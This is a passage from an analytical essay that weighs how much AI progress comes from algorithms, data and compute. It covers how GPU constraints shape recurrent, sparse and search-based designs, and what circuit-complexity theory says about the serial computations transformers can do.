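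The weakness of this approach is that developers adopted new algorithms and bought more chips in the same years, so one rarely changed without the other. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to isolate the effect of computation. They first needed a measure of capability that would last, since most benchmarks soon become too easy. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale with the formula

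score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply the score responds to the difference, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses the same method.

The team then split capability into two parts,

C = k log F + b,

where F is the number of training operations, k is the benefit of adding more of them, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the team used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. The models within a generation differ in size but share a recipe, so computation should explain most of the difference between them. On average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six,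 each year.

Leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year in total, and b accounts for slightly more than half of that. The rest corresponds to computation growing 4.5-fold each year, close to the 4.3-fold yearly growth since 2010 that Our World in Data reports for notable models.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because a small change in k changes it a lot. The first two LLaMA generations imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, but LLaMA 3.1 implies twentyfold. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that better algorithms help small and large models equally, because they lacked the data to test this.

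### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by training old and new designs. They changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as the way it represents word order or the procedure that adjusts its weights. Most changes brought less than a twofold gain. The team also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the individual gains suggested a 21.7-fold advantage, but the team measured only 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

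They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. The avoidable part of the loss fell as computation to the power −0.067 for the LSTMs and −0.093 for the transformers, so the transformers pulled further ahead as the models grew. With these exponents, the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39,

where C is now the computation used to train the transformer. Every tenfold increase in C multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. A transformer with several 2017-style parts, by contrast, improved with scale at almost the same rate as the modern one.

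Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to about 10²² operations, their figure for notable models in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. This gain is the product of a factor of 352 from the switch to transformers, 3.7 from balancing parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, and 2.6 from everything else. The two largest factors both depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At only 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought just a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of better chips.

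The extrapolation reaches 10²² operations, tens of thousands of times more than the team's largest runs used. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, the total can be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on transformers. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale than of how large that advantage has become.

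When an algorithm's benefit grows with scale, there is more than one correct way to divide the credit between them. Suppose a new method is worth twice the computation in a small model and 20 times the computation in a large one. A developer who adopts it and also uses 100 times as much computation gets the result the old method would have reached with 2,000 times as much. If you count the switch first, the algorithm contributed a factor of 2 and scale a factor of 1,000. If you count the extra computation first, scale contributed a factor of 100 and the algorithm a factor of 20. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithm's share is 9% on the first count and 39% on the second.

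The apparent speed of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twofold when compared with ordinary transformers. The advantage over LSTMs would keep growing as developers bought more chips, even if nobody invented anything.

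### Better data or better models?

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments leave out improvements in data. Patel and Jerry Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of algorithms and data separately. They trained small models using different combinations of published model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, and public text collections from the same period. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, drew on far more of the web and used a trained filter to select text likely to improve a model. Since the loss on one collection can't be compared with the loss on another, Patel and Han tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

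With 10¹⁹ training operations, the newer data brought a 12-fold gain and the newer model recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han also measured the two improvements together and found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As in the LSTM comparison, multiplying the separate gains, which here gives 44-fold, overstates the combined gain.

How the collections rank depends heavily on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored much worse than those trained on the 2019 web pages. Patel and Han suspect that such text does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The collections could have ranked differently on a programming test.

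The scale matters too, because 10¹⁹ operations is a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ that a leading model might use. Small models have little room for useless text, so they benefit most from careful filtering. Many improvements to the models keep long training runs stable or make them fit in memory, which helps little in a small run. Patel and Han think the main achievement of research on models was to make larger amounts of computation usable at all. Their result is good evidence that data quality matters, but the 12-to-3.7 ratio may not hold for large models.

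*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), a post on Beren Millidge's blog, also credits data with most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. It makes a partial exception for reinforcement learning, which required real advances in algorithms. But reinforcement learning also needed pretrained models that could already succeed at some tasks. Those models came from scale and better data, so scale, data and algorithms all contributed to the success of reinforcement learning.

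### Figures from inside a leading developer

The experiments by Gundlach's team and by Patel and Han cover only pretraining. Kaplan has since described how recent Claude models improved after both stages of training. He wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that these totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

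Kaplan also compared Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than o3, a reasoning model, but scored only 137 on the index to o3's 149. The index results come from tests with different settings, so small differences mean little, but o3's 12-point lead is hard to explain by pretraining alone.

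In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models. About half of the progress (52%, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%) therefore came from something that pretraining loss doesn't measure. Part of that half may still come from scale, because developers also used more computation for reinforcement learning and for reasoning at run time.

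Kaplan's figures are a limited measure of the industry. Anthropic has not published how much each new algorithm contributed, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times) notes in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). The claim also covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest and strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, as a reply to backslashN pointed out. Other developers may rely more on scale. Our World in Data lists an estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though outside estimates of this kind proved too high for Claude.

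A modest training run can also depend on a great deal of computation elsewhere. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of a developer's computation serves customers, but some of it pays for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

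speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experimental computation)^0.45.

With the same amount of labour, four times as much computation for experiments would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. The exponents behind this estimate are rough guesses, but researchers need computation to find out which ideas work. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithms may have driven most of the recent gains in Claude's abilities, and more chips may have helped researchers develop those algorithms.

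### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it compares | Includes better data? | Size of the models | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's team, 2024 | Published language models, 2012–2023 | Yes, not separated | Small to leading | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of leading models | Yes, not separated | Leading | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTMs and transformers, 2012–2023 | No | Small, extrapolated to 10²² operations | 2.1-fold |
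| Patel and Han | Model recipes and text collections, 2019–2025 | Yes, measured separately | Up to 10¹⁹ operations | 1.57-fold |

These differences compound quickly. Over six years, 1.57-fold a year comes to 15-fold and sixfold a year to almost 47,000-fold.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as an algorithm. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores, which rise when a model is trained with better reinforcement learning or reasons for longer. Epoch AI had earlier estimated, in work cited by Gundlach and colleagues, that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to ten times as much pretraining, although these models cost more to run. Experiments on pretraining miss these gains entirely, and they miss most of the benefit of designs that help only at large scale unless the researchers extrapolate to that scale.

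Estimates can be even higher when they measure how quickly the cost of matching an existing model's ability falls. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* takes this approach, and the discussion of it includes figures of 16- to 26-fold a year for some levels of ability. But later developers can train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which the leaders could not do. Ho and colleagues excluded such distilled models from their calculation because the final training run doesn't include all the computation used to produce them.

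Depending on the method, a third, a half or more of past progress could have come from something other than more training computation. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% or 80% for algorithms alone. None of these estimates is precise enough to show whether the share was 40% or 60%.

### Improving a recipe and replacing it

Even the low estimates are evidence that scale alone did not produce today's systems. Few supporters of the scaling view think it did, since their view allows for ordinary improvements, and most of the improvements in these studies are ordinary. Developers can filter their text better, balance parameters against data, keep training stable and add more reinforcement learning without replacing any central part of the system, which is still a transformer trained first to predict text and then on tasks.

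This record supports the weak-training view more than the missing-component view. If models with nearly the same pretraining loss can differ so much in ability, the training that follows pretraining must have been limiting what models could do. Developers have been reducing that limit with methods from the current approach. A supporter of the scaling view can therefore expect further progress from such methods, while Sutton or Sutskever can reply that the remaining weaknesses need a different kind of learning.

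The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the best precedent for the missing-component view. Developers replaced a central part of their systems, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this one change brought 72% of the efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that future progress may also depend on new architectures. A valuable component might still be undiscovered because much of the transformer's advantage shows up only in large models. A researcher with a small budget could test an equally good idea today and see little reason to pursue it. But the switch to transformers was a much smaller change than LeCun or Byrnes has in mind, since developers kept neural networks, gradient descent and the task of predicting the next word.

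Compute-equivalent gains also can't show that scaling will fail without a new component. A 352-fold gain means that an LSTM with 352 times the computation would have matched the transformer, assuming its scaling curve continued. If an old method levels off before matching the new one, no amount of computation is enough and the gain is undefined. The strong missing-component claim predicts that current methods will level off in this way before reaching general agency, but these studies can't test that because they measured only loss on ordinary text and benchmark scores.

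## Computations that GPUs run badly

Developers switched from LSTMs to transformers partly because GPUs can train a transformer on every word of a text at once. Some supporters of the missing-component view suspect that developers have also passed over other useful designs because GPUs run them slowly. A researcher with a new kind of network may find that it runs a hundred times slower than a transformer, give up on it, and never learn how well it would have worked at a larger size.

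### Arithmetic per byte

NVIDIA's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can fetch only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. A program therefore has to do roughly 300 operations for each byte it fetches, or the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data.

When a network processes a single sequence one step at a time, the chip uses each 16-bit weight for only one multiplication and one addition at each step. The weight takes up two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte and works at about 0.3% of its capacity.

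If the chip advances 300 sequences at once, it uses each weight 300 times per fetch and comes close to full speed, but no single sequence finishes any sooner. A network with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which an H100 needs about 4.2 milliseconds to read. If the chip has to read all the weights at every step, a sequence of 10,000 steps takes at least 42 seconds.

A transformer avoids this in training because the whole text is available from the start. With a text of 4,096 tokens, the chip can use each weight 4,096 times per fetch. The problem returns when the model writes its own text, because it must choose each token before it can start on the next. Reinforcement learning requires the model to write a lot of text, so transformers lose part of their advantage there.

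### Recurrence

A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it, called the state. At each token it computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where hₜ is the new state, hₜ₋₁ the old one and xₜ the current token. In the simplest version, f multiplies the old state by a matrix of weights, adds the input and squashes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Even in training, the network can't process token 500 until it has finished token 499.

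*M2RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how computing a recurrence step by step wastes a GPU. The chip divides each matrix multiplication among many small processors. After each step, every processor holds a piece of the new state that others need for the next step, so they have to exchange these pieces through main memory. The fast matrix units can also require batches of 16 sequences. A large model often leaves room for far fewer, and with only 4 sequences, 75% of the arithmetic in the recurrence is padding.

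Some recurrent networks avoid the wait by making f linear, so that hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ. Two steps then combine into one step of the same form:

h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

A GPU can use a parallel scan, which combines all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. A text of 4,096 tokens then takes 12 rounds instead of 4,096 steps. The scan does more arithmetic in total, but a GPU has spare arithmetic capacity. In *The Hyperscale Lottery*, Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues (2026) timed the recurrent part of the first version of Mamba on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. Working step by step, the GPU processed 585 tokens a second; with the parallel scan, it processed 18,002, although the scan needed 58% more operations.

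The shortcut fails if f contains a squashing function, because two such steps don't combine into one of the same form. Mamba therefore uses a linear recurrence, which limits what the network can compute. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) calls this limitation "dictated by necessity rather than choice."

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the hardware of the brain, thinks the transformer is a compromise of the same kind. He argues that GPU clusters can't run large, brain-like recurrent networks at high speed, so researchers use smaller transformers instead, which give up recurrence and some generality but train perhaps 10,000 times faster. He adds that transformers don't get this speed-up when they are used after training. At the time, he considered these two limitations together the main obstacle to AGI, but did not expect the obstacle to last long.

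The history only partly supports him. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers by the number of operations, not by hours on a chip, and the LSTMs still improved more slowly as they grew. Slow hardware can't explain that directly. The way recurrent networks learn may explain it. The training signal has to travel back through every step, and if each step shrinks it by 10%, less than 0.003% is left after 100 steps. The network then struggles to learn what it should have remembered from the start of a text.

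Another explanation, from Mishra and colleagues, is that older recurrent networks had too little memory. The size of that memory, the network's state, does depend on hardware, because updating a state of 1,024 numbers takes a matrix of about a million weights. If the matrix is too large for the processor's own memory, the processor has to read it from main memory at every step.

### Sparsity

Much of the arithmetic in a language model multiplies by zero, or could be made to. The layers that process each token separately account for over 80% of the operations in larger models, yet only a small fraction of their neurons respond to any one token. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), a Sakana AI and NVIDIA project, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues trained models with a mild penalty on neuron activity. More than 99% of the neurons in these layers then output zero for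 a typical token, with almost no loss of performance.

Standard software for skipping the silent neurons often runs slower than software that multiplies everything, even though skipping them should save a lot of time. The active neurons differ from token to token, so the chip has to find them, store their positions and fetch scattered weights. The usual way to pack the active values together also needs a complete row of results, but a GPU computes a row in pieces on different processors, which would have to wait for each other.

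Cetin and colleagues avoided this by packing the values within each piece, so that every processor could do its share of the packing as it finished the multiplication. For training they added a second storage format, because some tokens activated far more neurons than average. Their software ran models up to 20.5% faster and trained them up to 21.9% faster.

That gain is useful, but it is a small part of what sparsity could offer. The chip still has to do one of the three matrix multiplications in each of these layers in full, to find out which neurons are active. In a model where these layers account for 80% of the arithmetic, skipping 99% of the other two multiplications would remove about 53% of the total. With no overheads, the model would run about 2.1 times as fast. The mismatch with the chip and other overheads eliminate most of this possible saving.

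Even the full saving would only let the same model run on less compute, which is more like having more chips than like adding a missing component. Developers also have a form of sparsity that suits GPUs, the mixture of experts, which skips large blocks of weights at a time so that the remaining work is still dense matrix multiplication.

### Brains and GPUs

Sparsity matters more in arguments about the brain, where each neuron connects to a tiny share of the others and is silent most of the time. Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ operations a second a very conservative upper limit on what AGI needs. The brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, pass on at most about that many signals a second. The RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, can do a similar number of operations a second.

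A reader objected that the two numbers measure different things, because a GPU only reaches that speed on dense matrices. The cortex has at least ten possible local connections for every real one. A dense matrix for 10¹⁴ synapses would have 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros, and running it 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ operations a second. Storing only the real connections and fetching about one byte for each signal would instead require 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 fetches about 10¹² bytes a second, so this would take about 100 of them.

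Storage is an even bigger problem. At one byte per synapse, the weights would fill 100 terabytes, or the memory of more than 4,000 of these cards. The brain doesn't have to move weights between memory and a processor, because each synapse stores its own strength and does part of the computing.

Byrnes replied that nobody needs to copy the brain neuron by neuron. The 100 neurons in one of the cortex's small columns might work together as a single unit, which a programmer could write as a few instructions. He thinks a count of synapses overstates the brain's storage capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Dividing the 100 terabytes by 1,000 leaves 100 gigabytes, about four times what the card can hold. His guess that one gaming GPU would be enough is therefore right only if the stored knowledge takes up even less space.

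The dispute matters less for a company with a data centre. An engineer in the same discussion, who works on chips for running AI, estimated that enough data-centre GPUs to run a network as large as the brain would cost perhaps $50 million. Leading developers could easily afford that, but training such a network would take many experiments, and at that price few academic researchers could afford even one.

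### Search

Tree search also suits GPUs poorly, because the choice of which branch to explore next depends on the results from earlier ones. Byrnes's 2020 post *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* argues that some algorithms can't run efficiently inside a neural network, and gives Monte Carlo tree search as an example. DeepMind's AlphaZero used this method to look ahead in chess and Go. The search tries promising moves, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and spends more time on the branches that look best. DeepMind's engineers programmed it by hand rather than having the network learn it.

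Byrnes considered what would happen if an ordinary recurrent network learned this search through training. The network would have to simulate a step-by-step computer on a highly parallel chip, then run a different parallel algorithm on that simulated computer. He guessed that this might be a million times less efficient than the engineers' code, a gap far too large for a year or two of better chips to close. If general intelligence needed an algorithm like that, a pure neural network might never run it efficiently enough to be practical.

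Gwern objected that researchers had already done much of what the argument ruled out. TreeQN builds and searches a tree inside a neural network, without anything like a millionfold slowdown. A network can also learn the results of a search and then play a good move immediately. Gwern thought search mostly corrected occasional blind spots, and bet that a larger network without search could match DeepMind's MuZero given 10 to 1,000 times as much computation. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind had not tested MuZero at chess or Go without search, and that in a later study of Go on a small board, MuZero without search was weaker than a strong amateur program.

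Byrnes thanked Gwern and corrected the post to claim only that any *particular* architecture, such as the transformer, will be extremely inefficient at some kinds of computation. He said he should not have mentioned matrix multiplication and the other basic operations of neural networks, because he had not clearly defined which operations counted as basic. The usual neural network software also lets programmers look up stored values and choose between instructions, and he concluded that they could build far more with it than he had assumed. In 2023 he added a note warning readers not to assume he still agreed with all or even most of the post.

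The corrected claim is true but much weaker. It doesn't identify any computation that general agency needs and GPUs can't provide. AlphaZero combines ordinary code that manages the search tree with a network that judges the positions. A language model with access to a computer can also write a search program and run it on a conventional processor. Byrnes could still be right about searches over ideas that exist only inside the network, because a separate program can't read those ideas and so can't easily branch on them.

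### Constant small updates to the weights

Sutton's plan for agents that keep learning would also be expensive to run on today's chips. Developers can serve users cheaply because everyone shares the same weights. When 300 users share a 7-billion-weight model, the chip reads 14 gigabytes of weights to produce a token for each of them. If every user's copy had learned something different, the 300 copies would take up 4.2 terabytes, and the chips would have to read all of it to produce the same 300 tokens. If the weights changed after every token, the chips would also have to write the new values back to memory.

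This is a strong economic reason to freeze the weights, whatever the effect on intelligence. Constant learning is still possible on these chips, though expensive. Developers can reduce the cost by giving each user a small set of extra weights and sharing the rest. An agent doing valuable work for one large company might also justify its own copy of all the weights.

### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker named the general problem the "hardware lottery". An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Suitable hardware for neural networks took decades to arrive. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but conventional processors were too slow at matrix multiplication to train deep networks. GPUs, which companies had developed for video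 games, were much faster at it. In 2012 one large Google system used tens of thousands of processor cores, while AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular, used two GPUs.

Hooker's example of a possible loser in the hardware lottery is the capsule network, a design for recognising objects from different angles. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on conventional processors but very badly on GPUs. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have become important on other hardware. The whole hardware lottery argument has this difficulty, because a good idea lost to unsuitable hardware looks the same as a bad idea that runs slowly.

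In a post on the SIGARCH computer architecture blog, Google DeepMind engineers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg describe a feedback loop. Chips run certain algorithms well, those algorithms become dominant, and companies then design even more specialised chips for them. They also give the opposing argument that neural networks succeeded on merit because they kept improving with more computation, and that a standard kind of chip lets everyone benefit from the same improvements. They would make the successful chips more flexible instead of replacing them. GPUs were designed for graphics, and could run neural networks only because NVIDIA had made them programmable enough for other uses.

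GPU hardware has shaped the design of the Mamba family. Mamba-2 simplified how the network forgets old information so that GPUs could use their matrix units. Geens and colleagues argue that the simplification reduced the network's fine control over its memory. Mamba-3 then added arithmetic to each state update, to use processors that would otherwise be waiting for data. According to *Mamba-3* (2026), the new version does up to four times as many operations as Mamba-2 when generating text, in about the same time.

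A small chip serving one user has much less spare capacity for arithmetic than a data-centre GPU. Geens and colleagues modelled one that can do about 30 matrix operations for every byte it fetches, a tenth of the H100's ratio. They estimated that, at 880 million parameters, Mamba-3 would take 22% longer than Mamba-2 to read a prompt and use 28% more energy. At 15 million parameters, it would take 48% longer. They use the term "hyperscale lottery" because the designs that win are the ones that suit large data centres.

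These are estimates for a hypothetical chip, and the two delays come from different methods. The 48% comes from a simple calculation of the chip's best possible speed, which gives only about 13% for the larger model. The 22% comes from a more detailed simulation. The direction of the effect is still convincing because Mamba-3 does twice as many operations as Mamba-2 in this part of the network.

The same change improved the model. With 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-3 was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than a transformer on a set of language tests, and 1.9 points more accurate than Mamba-2. Mamba-3 also comes in a version without most of the extra arithmetic, which scored slightly lower. Hardware clearly influences which designs researchers pursue, but here it led them to a model that is better for large data centres and less suited to phones and robots.

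### Training recurrent networks in parallel

A more direct test is to make a neglected design fast and see how good it is. Danieli and colleagues, who work at Apple, did this for recurrent networks with squashing functions. Their method begins with a guess for all the states at once and measures how far each one is from what the network's rule requires. It then replaces the rule with a straight-line approximation near the guess, an old technique called Newton's method. The correction δₜ to each state follows

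δₜ = Jₜδₜ₋₁ + rₜ,

where rₜ is the error at that step and Jₜ describes how a small change in one state affects the next. This is a linear recurrence, so the chip can solve it with a parallel scan. The method repeats the procedure with the corrected states, and three rounds were enough for the networks the team tested. It ran up to 665 times faster than going through the text step by step.

But for a state of 1,000 numbers, Jₜ has a million entries, and multiplying two such matrices takes about a billion multiplications. Danieli and colleagues avoided this by redesigning the networks so that each number in the state depends only on its own previous value and the input. Later layers then have to mix the numbers together.

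Versions of two classic designs, the LSTM and the similar but simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit), reached perplexities of 9.16 and 9.19 with about 7 billion parameters each, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba-2 (lower is better). By Kaplan and colleagues' rule that loss is roughly proportional to computation to the power −0.05, the transformer would need about 1.5 times as much computation to match the LSTM. None of the four models did much better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so the comparison provides little evidence about harder kinds of reasoning.

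Mishra and colleagues think the redesign removed too much, because a recurrent network gains much of its power from mixing the numbers in its state. Their own network, M2RNN, keeps the mixing and accepts that the steps have to run in order. It arranges the state as a table of numbers, H, and updates it in two steps:

Z = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kvᵀ),

Hₜ = fHₜ₋₁ + (1 − f)Z.

W is a small matrix of weights, kvᵀ adds new information from the current token to the table, and f, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old table to keep. A 64-by-16 table holds 1,024 numbers, but W needs only 256 weights. An ordinary state of that size would need about a million. The multiplication also fits the GPU's matrix units without padding.

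The team trained models on 100 billion tokens. Each model had 7 billion parameters, of which about 1.1 billion were active for each token. Some of the models combined recurrent layers with attention layers, with one attention layer in every eight.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 14.94 | 61.8% |
| GRU | 14.80 | 64.4% |
| Mamba-2 (linear) | 13.73 | 65.2% |
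| M2RNN | 13.80 | 65.2% |
| Attention and Mamba-2 | 13.10 | 65.0% |
| Attention and M2RNN | 13.00 | 65.6% |
| Attention and Gated DeltaNet (linear) | 13.51 | 64.6% |
| The same, with one layer replaced by M2RNN | 13.07 | 65.8% |

Replacing a single layer brought most of the benefit and slowed training by no more than 6%. So if a little recurrence of this kind proves valuable, developers can add it on the GPUs they already have. Recurrent networks without attention are still worse at finding a particular fact in a long text, because they have to fit everything into a fixed-size state.

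*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) also addresses the fading training signal, which Newton's method does not fix. A transformer first learns to compress the text so far into a memory from which another transformer can predict what follows. The recurrent network then learns only to produce the next memory from the current one and the next token. Each step is a separate training example, so the chip can train on them in parallel, and no signal has to travel back through hundreds of steps. A short final stage runs the steps in order to teach the network to handle its own small errors.

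Networks trained this way did better than conventionally trained ones on all five artificial tasks in the study, including copying text and retrieving a fact. They also generated much better images of handwritten digits, one pixel at a time. But on simple children's stories, they needed about as much data as conventionally trained networks. The experiments were small, with the main training comparisons limited to a day on one GPU. The recurrent network may also inherit its teacher's limitations, and it would then need further training by the slow method to overcome them.

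### What would reveal a hidden design

GPUs already run linear recurrence well, so their limits have mainly discouraged the use of nonlinear recurrence. So far, using nonlinear recurrence has made little difference to average prediction. M2RNN, which uses it, did about as well as Mamba-2 on its own and slightly better when combined with attention. The simplest explanation is that, at least in this case, the hardware had not kept researchers from a much better model.

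But average prediction may be the wrong measure, since most text doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps. Mishra and colleagues' models also took only roughly 7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, about 150,000 times fewer than the 10²⁶ that a leading model might use. Much of the transformer's own advantage over the LSTM appeared only as models grew.

A better test would train a neglected design at several sizes and count operations instead of hours or dollars. Suppose the avoidable part of its loss fell as computation to the power −0.11, compared with −0.093 for the transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, and the two designs performed equally at 10²⁰ operations. At 10²⁶ operations, a transformer would need about 12 times as much computation to match the new design. If the new design also ran 100 times slower on a GPU, every developer would sensibly choose the transformer. The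 hardware would then be the reason a better design went unused, and a gain of that size could justify building a new chip.

Nobody has published such a result for a design that GPUs run badly. Such a result would be stronger evidence for a missing component if the new design also solved problems on which transformers had stopped improving, even when they could write out their reasoning and use tools. The most likely problems of this kind are long computations in which every step depends on the one before it.

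## Whether transformers can carry out long serial computations

Theorists have proved a good deal about serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another because each needs the previous one's result. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but people working together could do it in three rounds. They would add four pairs, then add the results in pairs, then add the last two, so the serial depth is three.

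### What one forward pass can compute

Theorists measure serial depth by modeling a computation as a circuit, a network of simple parts called gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. The depth of the circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input becomes. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or "majority" (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and each can take any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow only as a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³, which rules out storing the answer to every possible input. Circuits within these limits can still count, sort and multiply long numbers.

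Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass. Each layer processes all the tokens at once. The hardest part is attention's weighted average over n tokens, which majority gates can compute in a fixed number of steps. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore has a fixed total depth.

The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and that each number inside the network has at most about log n bits of precision, where n is the input length. Real models use a fixed precision, usually 16 or 32 bits, which is even more restrictive. The proof also assumes that the model doesn't read its own output. It rules out exact solutions only for inputs beyond some unspecified length, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve short cases of a problem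 outside TC0.

"The Parallelism Tradeoff" suggests that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit. Linear recurrent networks such as Mamba fit this pattern because they also stay within TC0. An LSTM can go beyond TC0 because its nonlinear steps have to run in order, which is also why it runs poorly on GPUs.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two at a time. The task is to say where each cup is after n swaps. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two positions gives BACDE, and then swapping the second and third gives BCADE. Doing the same two swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE, so the order of the swaps matters.

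The obvious method applies the n swaps one at a time, which takes n steps. A parallel scan is faster. It combines neighbouring swaps into rearrangements, then keeps combining the results in pairs. Each combination is a simple look-up because five cups have only 120 possible rearrangements. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million. But the number of rounds still grows with n, so a network with a fixed number of layers will eventually have too few layers unless it can use a faster method.

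The trick for two cups is to count the swaps. If the number is odd, the cups have changed places. Mathematicians also know fixed-depth methods for three and four cups, but nobody has found one for five. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. A fixed-depth method for five cups would therefore mean that TC0 and NC1 are the same class.

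Most theorists believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online collection of open problems, still treated the question as open in August 2026. That month, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) noted in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that TC0 might even equal P, the seemingly much larger class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November did not settle the question because, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they concern circuits that add and multiply numbers.

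Even if TC0 and NC1 differ, the theorem matters little in practice for this problem. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model has 62 layers. If each layer can do one round of combining, 20 layers are enough for a million swaps, which is more than most context windows could hold. When a model of that size loses track of a few dozen cups, the more likely reason is that it never learned the method.

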